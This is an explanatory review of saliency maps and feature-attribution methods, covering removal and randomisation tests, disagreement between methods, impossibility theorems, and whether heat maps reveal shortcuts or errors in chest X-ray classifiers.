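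Wang and Wang demonstrated this with a deletion test on ordinary photographs. They compared removing the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, a popular method for making saliency maps, with removing pixels at random. At first, random removal lowered the model's score faster, so by the test's standard a random map, which contains no information about the model, was the better explanation. Random removal speckles the whole image, whereas Grad-CAM's top pixels form a connected patch. When they removed random pixels within the area that Grad-CAM ranked highest, the score fell faster still. Grad-CAM had therefore found something relevant, but the speckling also caused a lot of the drop in score.

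In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect can be. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of photographs in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the remaining tenth of the pixels, but the original network could not use it because the altered images were so different from those it was trained on.

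A control helps somewhat. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares removing the words that an explanation ranks highest with removing the same number of random words. For the chest film, the developer could cover a patch of the same size and shape elsewhere along the edge. If the model's output then falls by only 0.02, the odd look of a covered patch is unlikely to account for the drop of 0.60.

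### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough answer called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a saliency map for every training and test image and replace the top-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat the training five times because networks trained on the same data differ slightly. Since the new network was trained on images with replaced pixels, a drop in accuracy should mean that the original pixels carried information.

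For three common kinds of map (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation), removing the top-ranked pixels and retraining the model hurt accuracy no more than removing random ones, and often less. Without retraining, the same maps had seemed to work. Two other methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from fifteen noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

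After retraining, the test no longer examines the original model. *GANMEX* (2020), which introduces its own method, notes that the score indicates how well a map identifies the key features of the dataset, and is less informative about one particular network. If the developer of the pneumonia model blanks out the markers in all the films and retrains, the new network may learn to use the opacities, or some other trace of the hospital such as the scanner's contrast. Accuracy might hardly change, and a map that had correctly pointed to the marker would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed, so they test several levels of removal in the hope of seeing a sudden drop.

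Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another problem with the test. Blurring a saliency map before the test improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses only the map and so can't add information about the model. Another way of smoothing the maps improved the score in 74. Some of the gains were small, and the results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive. The likely cause is that blurred maps remove solid patches, and losing these hurts a network's accuracy more than losing scattered pixels. On a set of bird photographs, the retrained network's accuracy was 28% when a random rectangle covering half of the image was blanked out, and 71% when half of the pixels were blanked out at random. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects while the other maps removed scattered pixels,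 so part of these two methods' lead may come from the shape of what they removed.

### Planting a known reason

Testing an explanation is easier when the tester already knows which features matter, and one way to know is to create the data artificially. Hooker and colleagues generated examples of sixteen numbers each, only four of which carried information about the label. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this entirely wrong ranking would have passed the usual test. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until the useless features were gone.

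Wang and Wang examined the Pointing Game by planting a known reason in a model. The Pointing Game checks whether the pixel an explanation ranks highest lies inside a box that people have drawn around the object. They used a simple linear model that recognises handwritten digits, whose explanation is exact because each pixel's contribution is its weight times its brightness. They changed the weights so that the top left corner always contributed most, and by the same amount to the score for every digit. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%. The explanation was as faithful as before, but the pixel it correctly ranked highest was now outside the box.

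The example is a slightly weaker criticism than it looks. The corner raises the scores for all ten digits equally, so it can't explain why the model read a 7 rather than a 1. Miller's survey suggests that people usually want this kind of contrastive explanation, which would leave the corner out. But the Pointing Game would still give a low score to a faithful explanation of the pneumonia model, because the marker does change that model's answer.

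A developer can test heat maps by adding such a marker only to pneumonia films before training, then checking whether the maps highlight it. The developer must also confirm that the model uses the marker, for example by adding it to healthy films and seeing whether the pneumonia score rises. If the model does use the marker and the maps miss it, the explanation method has clearly failed. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the method is faithful, because a method that finds a small bright object in a corner may still miss a slight difference in contrast across the whole film.

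A model in daily use also has no planted answer, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They examine a tool that describes a language model's internal states in English. Its training rewards a description if a second network can reconstruct the state from it, but a description can allow this and still be wrong about what the state does. They argue that every explanation needs an independent check, one that could refute it and that the tool's training could not have adapted to.

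Their example of such a check comes from Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who in 2025 asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a feature inside the network that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If it had still answered "Austin", their explanation would have been wrong. Another check that an explanation can fail is to scramble a network's weights and see whether its heat maps change. Šekrst and Geld would rate an explanation by the share of its predictions that come true, which fits the view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

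For the pneumonia model, the developer could replace the marker on the film with the other hospital's marker and leave the opacity unchanged. Every film in the training data carried one of the two markers, so the edited film resembles one the model could have been trained on. If the marker was the reason for the prediction, the probability should fall sharply. If it stays near 0.90, the marker explanation is wrong too.

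## How do saliency maps work, and do they reflect the model?

The developer of the pneumonia model could test the hospital marker because somebody already suspected it. A saliency map is supposed to show which parts of an image to suspect. The network outputs a single number for each X-ray, but the map needs tens of thousands, one for each pixel. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a problem with one equation and so many unknowns has infinitely many solutions. Every attribution method therefore adds its own assumptions to arrive at one map.

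### Five methods on one small model

An invented model with two inputs is enough to compare most of the methods by hand. It estimates the risk of pneumonia from a cough (a) and a fever (b), each of which is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. The risk is 0.1 with neither symptom, 0.2 with only the cough, 0.3 with only the fever and 0.9 with both. This formula gives all four values:

s = 0.1 + 0.1a + 0.2b + 0.5ab

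The last term is a joint effect, which adds 0.5 only when the patient has both symptoms, as this patient does.

The simplest method is the plain gradient. It scores each feature by how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly:

gradient_i = ∂s/∂x_i

For this patient, the cough gets 0.1 + 0.5b = 0.6 and the fever gets 0.2 + 0.5a = 0.7. In a deep network, one backward pass through the layers gives the gradient for every pixel, so the method takes little compute. It assumes that tiny changes are the ones that matter. Suppose a network's score rises as an opacity gets denser and then levels off. On a film with a very dense opacity, the gradient is zero, although removing the opacity would change the score a lot.

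Integrated Gradients was designed for this problem. It starts from a baseline x̄, an input that stands for the absence of everything, often a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂x_i dt

With "no symptoms" as the baseline, the gradient for the cough at a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the patient is 0.1 + 0.5t. The cough's score is the average of this gradient, 0.35, and the fever's is 0.45. The two scores add up to 0.8, the patient's risk minus the baseline risk. Researchers call this property completeness. The dense opacity now gets credit too, because the line from black to white passes through the darker greys at which the score was still rising. The method's weak point is the baseline. If it is black, every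 black pixel in the film gets a score of zero, because x_i − x̄_i is zero, even if the network treats dark, air-filled lung as evidence of health.

Grad-CAM needs a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids A¹, A² and so on, each recording where one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the Z cells of each grid to get a weight for that grid, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero:

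α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂s/∂A^k_ij

map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose there are two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with a value of 2 in the first grid and 1 in the second scores 0.8. A cell with values of 0 and 3 would score −0.6, but the map shows negative scores as zero, so the reader never sees the evidence against the diagnosis. The method also assumes that a pattern counts equally wherever it occurs, and that each cell still corresponds to the same place in the image. The grid may be only seven cells by seven, and the software stretches it over the whole image, so the smooth patches on a heat map are far coarser than the image beneath them.

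LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, doesn't use the network's internals. The software makes many altered copies z of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results by choosing the coefficients w that minimise

Σ_z π(z) × (s(z) − w₀ − Σ_i w_i z_i)²

The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and most versions add a penalty that keeps the formula simple. The coefficients are the explanation. This patient has only four possible copies, counting the original. If all four get the same weight and there is no penalty, the coefficients are 0.35 and 0.45, but the fitted formula gives the patient a risk of 0.775 instead of 0.9. If the copy with neither symptom gets no weight, the formula fits the other three exactly and the coefficients are 0.6 and 0.7. Somebody has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and that choice determines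 whether LIME agrees with Integrated Gradients or with the plain gradient.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, adapts a rule by the economist Lloyd Shapley for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The features join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the output when it joins. Since the credit depends on the order, the rule averages over all possible orders:

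| Order | Credit to the cough | Credit to the fever |
|---|---|---|
| Cough first | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Fever first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.45 |

For n features the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [s(S and i) − s(S)]

where S runs over every set of the other features, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before feature i.

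On its own, the cough adds 0.1 to the risk and the fever adds 0.2. The remaining 0.5 comes from having both, and the Shapley values split it equally between the two symptoms without showing that it is a joint effect. Another model might give a risk of 0.1 with neither symptom, 0.45 with only the cough, 0.55 with only the fever and 0.9 with both. This model has no joint effect, yet its Shapley values are also 0.35 for the cough and 0.45 for the fever. If the fever turns out to be a thermometer error, the risk falls to 0.2 in the first model but only to 0.45 in the second. A doctor who had seen only the Shapley values could not have known which to expect. This matters even more when the two features come from different kinds of data, such as an X-ray and a patient's notes.

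Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so SHAP software usually works with a sample of them. It also has to fill in a value for each feature left out of a subset, because most models need a number for every input. It usually takes these values from other people's records and averages the results. Filling in values without regard to the patient's other features can create patients who could not exist. Using only values from similar patients avoids this, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that this version can give a large score to a feature that the model ignores.

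### Randomising the network

None of these formulas guarantees that a map reflects much of what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, which destroys everything the network learned. The other shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. If the map of an image hardly changes in the first test, it can't depend much on the trained weights, and if it hardly changes in the second, it can't depend much on the link between images and labels. For example, they argue that if maps of CT scans stayed the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random, the maps could never have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

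The tests used Inception v3, a photograph classifier trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. The methods tested included the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, but not LIME or SHAP. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient whose maps look cleaner. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Guided backpropagation also discards negative gradients on the backward pass through these units, so it cannot show what counted against an output. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

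In the weights test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3 in 17 stages, working back from the output towards the image, and compared each new map with the original. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely did, even when no trained weights were left.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In one picture of a bird, a viewer could still make out the bird after several stages of randomization. The ranking of the pixels by the absolute size of their scores also stayed similar, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The likely reason is that the formula multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the result still looks like a bird even when the gradients are random.

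In the labels test, the researchers trained the networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero's strokes, so its map would have looked sensible even though the network had learned nothing about zeros.

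Adebayo and colleagues noticed that several kinds of saliency map resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. They worked out why for a network with a single convolutional layer. Inside a uniform area, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the set of active units changes, so the gradient changes too. An object's outline can therefore appear in a map regardless of what the network has learned. People tend to take the outline as a good sign because they expected the network to rely on the object.

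The results also depend on the measure of similarity. Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did when compared by structural similarity, which measures how alike two pictures look. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass.

### Is the method at fault, or the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could have produced these results. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network reacts to it, and the correct maps for the trained and random networks may look alike. ImageNet photographs often have a similar problem because they show one object in the centre.

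They therefore built tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, some images contained a digit and an added rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, each image combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. It did as well as the plain gradient on these tasks.

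This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. But the evidence is mainly example maps for two methods, and the original result is still a concern. If a radiologist's software would produce nearly the same map from an untrained network, the radiologist learns nothing from that map, whether the cause is the method or the task. The developer of the pneumonia model should therefore run the test on that model with chest films, rather than rely on a result for photographs of birds.

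Later work on object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they find in a picture, supports this. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, randomised the weights of three detectors and rated the resulting maps by eye on six features, such as whether the texture had changed. A higher score meant that the maps were more sensitive to the weights:

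| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Averaging the maps over noisy copies of the image gave the same scores. The detector mattered more than the method, partly because EfficientDet-D0 has none of the units at which guided backpropagation discards negative gradients, so on that detector the method becomes the plain gradient. In Faster R-CNN, a checkerboard pattern dominated the guided backpropagation maps of the random network. The ratings cover only 15 images, and the pass mark is unclear because Padmanabhan and colleagues write in their results that all the methods pass, but in their conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. They ran the labels test on only one type of detector.

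Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them, came into wide use after the original tests. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) restricted this mixing so that the network's score is the sum of the patches' contributions, and they display those contributions as a map. When they randomised the weights, the correlation between the new maps and the originals fell below 0.5 and then stayed low. They ran this check on their own design, so it provides little evidence about maps for ordinary transformers. In the insertion test on ImageNet, where higher is better, Grad-CAM maps for the same network scored 0.49 and the built-in maps 0.57, so Grad-CAM did not fully recover the contributions even in a network designed to make them separable.

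A map meant to explain what a network has learned must pass a randomisation test, at least on a task where the correct map should change, but passing is far from sufficient. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and printed coloured noise would pass, because its maps would change completely with every change to the weights, yet they would explain nothing. Among real methods, the plain gradient passed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues but did no better than a random ranking in Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test.

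### When methods disagree about the same prediction

If several methods pass, a developer might hope that they at least agree. They can disagree even about the bank's loan formula, where nobody has to approximate anything. These are three attributions for the refused applicant:

| Feature | Gradient | Gradient × input | Shapley value, compared with the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.8 |
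| Years at address | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Monthly income (thousands of euros) | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Loan (thousands of euros) | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Years in job | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Other credit applications | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

After unpaid bills, the most important feature is her income in the first two columns and her time at the address in the last. Her income counts in her favor in the middle column, because any income raises the score, and against her in the last, because she earns less than average. All the numbers are correct. The gradient gives the effect of one more unit, so it depends on the units used. If income were measured in euros instead of thousands of euros, its gradient would fall from 0.5 to 0.0005 and income would drop to last place. Integrated Gradients would reproduce the middle column with a baseline of zeros and the last column with the average applicant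 as the baseline.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in American companies who use explanation methods. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They counted it as a disagreement when the top five to ten features differed, came in a different order or had opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

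The researchers turned these answers into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. For the refused applicant, the last two columns share only the unpaid bills among their top three features, so their feature agreement at k = 3 is 1/3. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign.

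They compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods. One of the models was a neural network that used seven features to predict the risk category a program called COMPAS would assign to a criminal defendant. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with gradient × input. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, much as in the loan example. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

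Explanation methods disagreed more when there were more features. In a network that sorts news stories by topic, rank agreement for the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. For photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large regions that people had outlined in advance. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. Participants often chose a method for its theory or its publication date, or because they were used to applying LIME and SHAP to tabular data. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, which means they were choosing for plausibility. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used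 personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The group was small, but its choices show how easily people can resolve a conflict by picking the explanation they expected.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adding agreement between explanation methods to a network's training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods agree. But agreement is a poor substitute for faithfulness. Two methods may agree because the network has become simpler and easier to explain, or because both miss the same thing, and developers would need one of the removal tests to find out which.

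### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better approximations would not remove all of these problems. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which Chaszczewicz used to argue against general-purpose explanations, applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients, partly because both methods are complete.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants only by monthly income, and the baseline income is €1,000. An applicant earns €3,000 and wants to know whether earning more would improve their score.

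| Monthly income | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| €1,000 (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| €3,000 (applicant) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| €3,500 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score, so it is 0.4 for both models. Yet a raise would help her under model 1 and hurt her under model 2. The attribution compares her with a distant baseline, but she wants to know what happens near her own income.

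Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of features. They keep whatever behaviour someone wants the model to have near the applicant and change the model further away until the feature's attribution reaches any chosen value. They assume that the feature can vary continuously within a range around the applicant, that at least part of the baseline lies outside that range, and that the type of model is flexible enough to be changed in this way, as ordinary neural networks are.

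Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of error rates. Suppose the applicant uses the attribution to decide whether her score rises or falls with income. They prove that her lowest probability of being right among all models where it rises, plus her lowest among all models where it falls, is at most 1, which she could also achieve by tossing a coin. A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that more of a feature would raise the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature. They mention a published analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

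The theorem describes the worst case, which trained models may rarely reach. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it seems, because the experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature, and people rarely read heat maps pixel by pixel.

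All these methods still correctly recover how a linear model behaves, once the reader accounts for the baseline. The plain gradient reliably shows whether an output reacts to a sufficiently small change in the input. A guarantee may also exist for some narrower type of model, if someone can show that the model in question is of that type.

The most general alternative to attribution is to change the feature, run the model again, and repeat with other values. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when the output never changes by more than the input does. Their formula requires five runs to detect, with at least 90% probability, that a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by more than 0.01, and the test never flags a feature that has no effect. For ten features that may act together, it requires about 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with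 the number of features.

The developer who covered the hospital marker was querying the model in this way, treating the whole marker as one feature. A few runs were enough because the developer already suspected the marker. A developer with no suspicion to test couldn't try every patch and combination of patches on a film, so a saliency map may still be worth computing to suggest where to start.

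## Do saliency maps show when a medical image model is wrong?

A developer who suspects a problem after seeing a saliency map can test the suspicion by editing some images. A radiologist who sees the map beside an output has no time for that and has to decide whether to believe the output. People who recommend saliency maps as a safeguard may be claiming that the map highlights the area a radiologist would point to, that it reveals a shortcut the model has learned, or that it shows when a particular output is wrong.

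A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the disease, like the hospital marker in the invented pneumonia model. Suppose a faithful map for that model highlights the marker on the film of a patient who really has pneumonia. The map reveals the shortcut and misses the spot where a radiologist would point, yet the output is correct, so evidence for one of the claims is not evidence for the others.

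### Comparing maps with radiologists

Saporta and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2022, using chest X-rays from Stanford. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the X-rays. Three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The researchers then scored this second group and seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, against the first group's outlines. One measure was the hit rate, or Pointing Game score, which is how often the marked point or the map's highest-valued pixel falls inside the outline.

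All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but its hit rate was 29% below the radiologists' on average, and 66% below for lung lesions. The maps did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists for two of the ten findings on the other measure, the overlap between the map and the outline.

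In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) reused this benchmark for a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, both trained on films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On 520 findings, Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. The size of the finding again seemed to matter. For DenseNet-121, the map's peak fell inside the radiologist's box for 96% of enlarged hearts in the NIH films, but for only 5% of pleural thickenings (a thickened lining of the lung) in films from Vietnam.

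When a saliency map misses a finding, the problem can lie in the model or in the map. Saporta and colleagues' network was very good at recognising X-rays that showed support devices such as tubes and wires, but Grad-CAM's hit rate for these devices was only 0.355. The map could be too coarse. In Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121, for example, Grad-CAM divides an image of 320 by 320 pixels into a ten by ten grid, so each cell is 32 pixels wide and the map's peak can easily land beside a thin tube. But the network may also have learned to recognise something that goes with tubes, such as the way a very ill patient lies for the X-ray, and then a faithful map should miss the tube. Covering the tube and running the model again would help to distinguish these two explanations. Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that their own comparison could not separate them.

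Grad-CAM did better in an eye-tracking study. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of five radiologists who had all read the same 91 chest films. On a plain correlation, an outline of the lungs matched the radiologists' gaze (0.637) as well as another radiologist's gaze did (0.632), so a map can score well on that measure just by marking the lungs. The researchers therefore subtracted the score that an average gaze pattern would get. The best Grad-CAM map then scored 0.029 and another radiologist 0.028. On a second corrected measure, where 0.5 is chance, the map scored 0.529 and another radiologist 0.558.

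This is weak support for heat maps. Once the common pattern was removed, the radiologists hardly agreed with each other, so matching them was easy. The best map was also an average of the maps for all fourteen labels, including those for findings absent from the film, so it could not have explained any single output.

### Finding a shortcut

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what they had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). The X-rays without COVID-19 came from NIH, and the 408 with it came from figures in publications and from websites, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays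 from Spain.

They then made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The baselines here were films without COVID-19. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the film, the corners of the image, or the shoulders.

The researchers also tested the network by editing the films. In one pair, they swapped the side markers between a patient with COVID-19 and one without. This multiplied the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the healthy patient and divided them by about 280 for the other. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the healthy patient's odds by more than the marker had, and none lowered the other patient's odds by as much. Moving the shoulders to the top corners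 of a film also raised the odds far more than moving random patches there.

The researchers also trained a second kind of network to redraw films without COVID-19 to resemble films with it, and the reverse. This network changed the density of the lungs, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image. The original networks usually assigned the redrawn films to the other class, so the redrawing had changed features that those networks used.

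DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to use explanation methods before a model reaches the clinic. They have a good reason to look beyond test results, because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. For example, their networks could recognise a patient's sex on films from either source. If more men than women have the disease in both places, a model that relies on sex will look accurate in both.

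But according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the researchers suspected before they saw the maps that models trained on so little data about a new disease would probably learn shortcuts. The maps gave them specific possible shortcuts to test. Someone without that suspicion might have looked at a few maps that highlighted the lungs and stopped there. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers went on to audit hundreds of models and again found both kinds of map.

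In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much spotting a model's shortcut from an explanation depends on knowing what to look for. They planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. Each shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and appeared only in images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on it if at least 85% of these images switched to the class with the shortcut, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

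They compared maps on a scale of visual similarity, where 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the tag, film shows it: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model, film shows the tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
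| Film without the tag: similarity between the two models' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that the maps mark a visible shortcut when it is in the film. The middle row shows that they also tend to mark the tag when the model ignores it, so a developer who sees a highlighted marker still has to remove it and run the model again, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

The bottom row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look at films without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. The numbers support this less clearly, since similarities below 0.4 mean that the two models' maps did differ. But a developer usually has only one of the models, and its maps can't mark a tag that isn't there. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it, even in images that had the blur.

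They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 if they saw SmoothGrad maps and 4 if they saw no explanation. The maps made them a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Participants who had been warned also gave it a median of 3 with SmoothGrad. The warned group rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2, only when the explanation scored how strongly the output depended on a concept. The user has to define that concept in advance, so this method can only find shortcuts that somebody has thought of. The participants were not radiologists, and the images were of dogs, so the result may not carry over to a hospital.

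*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some post hoc explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation reveal them. But even if the maps contain this information, a person has to notice it, and most participants in the experiment did not.

A problem like the blurred background also occurs in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that films with and without COVID-19 in COVIDx, a widely available collection, differed in sharpness and contrast. A network can use such a difference, but a heat map can't mark it in one place because sharpness and contrast are properties of the whole film. The researchers found the difference without heat maps, by training separate classifiers that each respond to one kind of shortcut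 and checking whether any of them could tell the positive films from the negative ones. Three other collections, which medical professionals had put together, showed no such difference.

### Warning about a single output

Even a model with no known shortcut makes mistakes, and the radiologist wants to know which outputs are wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps help identify these errors when a model is used at a new hospital. They ran their two networks on 21,834 films from NIH, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi, and looked at up to twelve findings per film. Each finding on each film counted as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per network. Between 47% and 66% of the positive outputs, or flags, were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

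To score tens of thousands of maps automatically, they measured how much of the heat falls on the chest. Software outlined the chest region on each film, and they computed the map's enrichment:

E = (share of the heat inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the chest region covers half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, E is 1.6. Heat spread evenly over the image gives an E of 1. If heat maps warn of errors by showing that the model used the wrong part of the image, wrong flags should have a lower E than correct ones.

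The model's own confidence is the obvious alternative to saliency maps for spotting errors. The researchers measured it by combining how far the model's output lay from the threshold with how little that output changed when they mirrored the film. They fitted the formula for combining these on half of the NIH test patients, once with enrichment and once without, and applied both versions to the other half and to the new hospitals. Each result below is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

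| Network and site | Enrichment alone | Confidence | Confidence and enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

A network's confidence only modestly predicts its errors, and adding enrichment barely improves the prediction. The largest gain in the table is about 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. The typical E for DenseNet-121 was about 1.6 whether the flag was right or wrong. The maps did depend on what the networks had learned, since they changed completely when the researchers randomised the weights.

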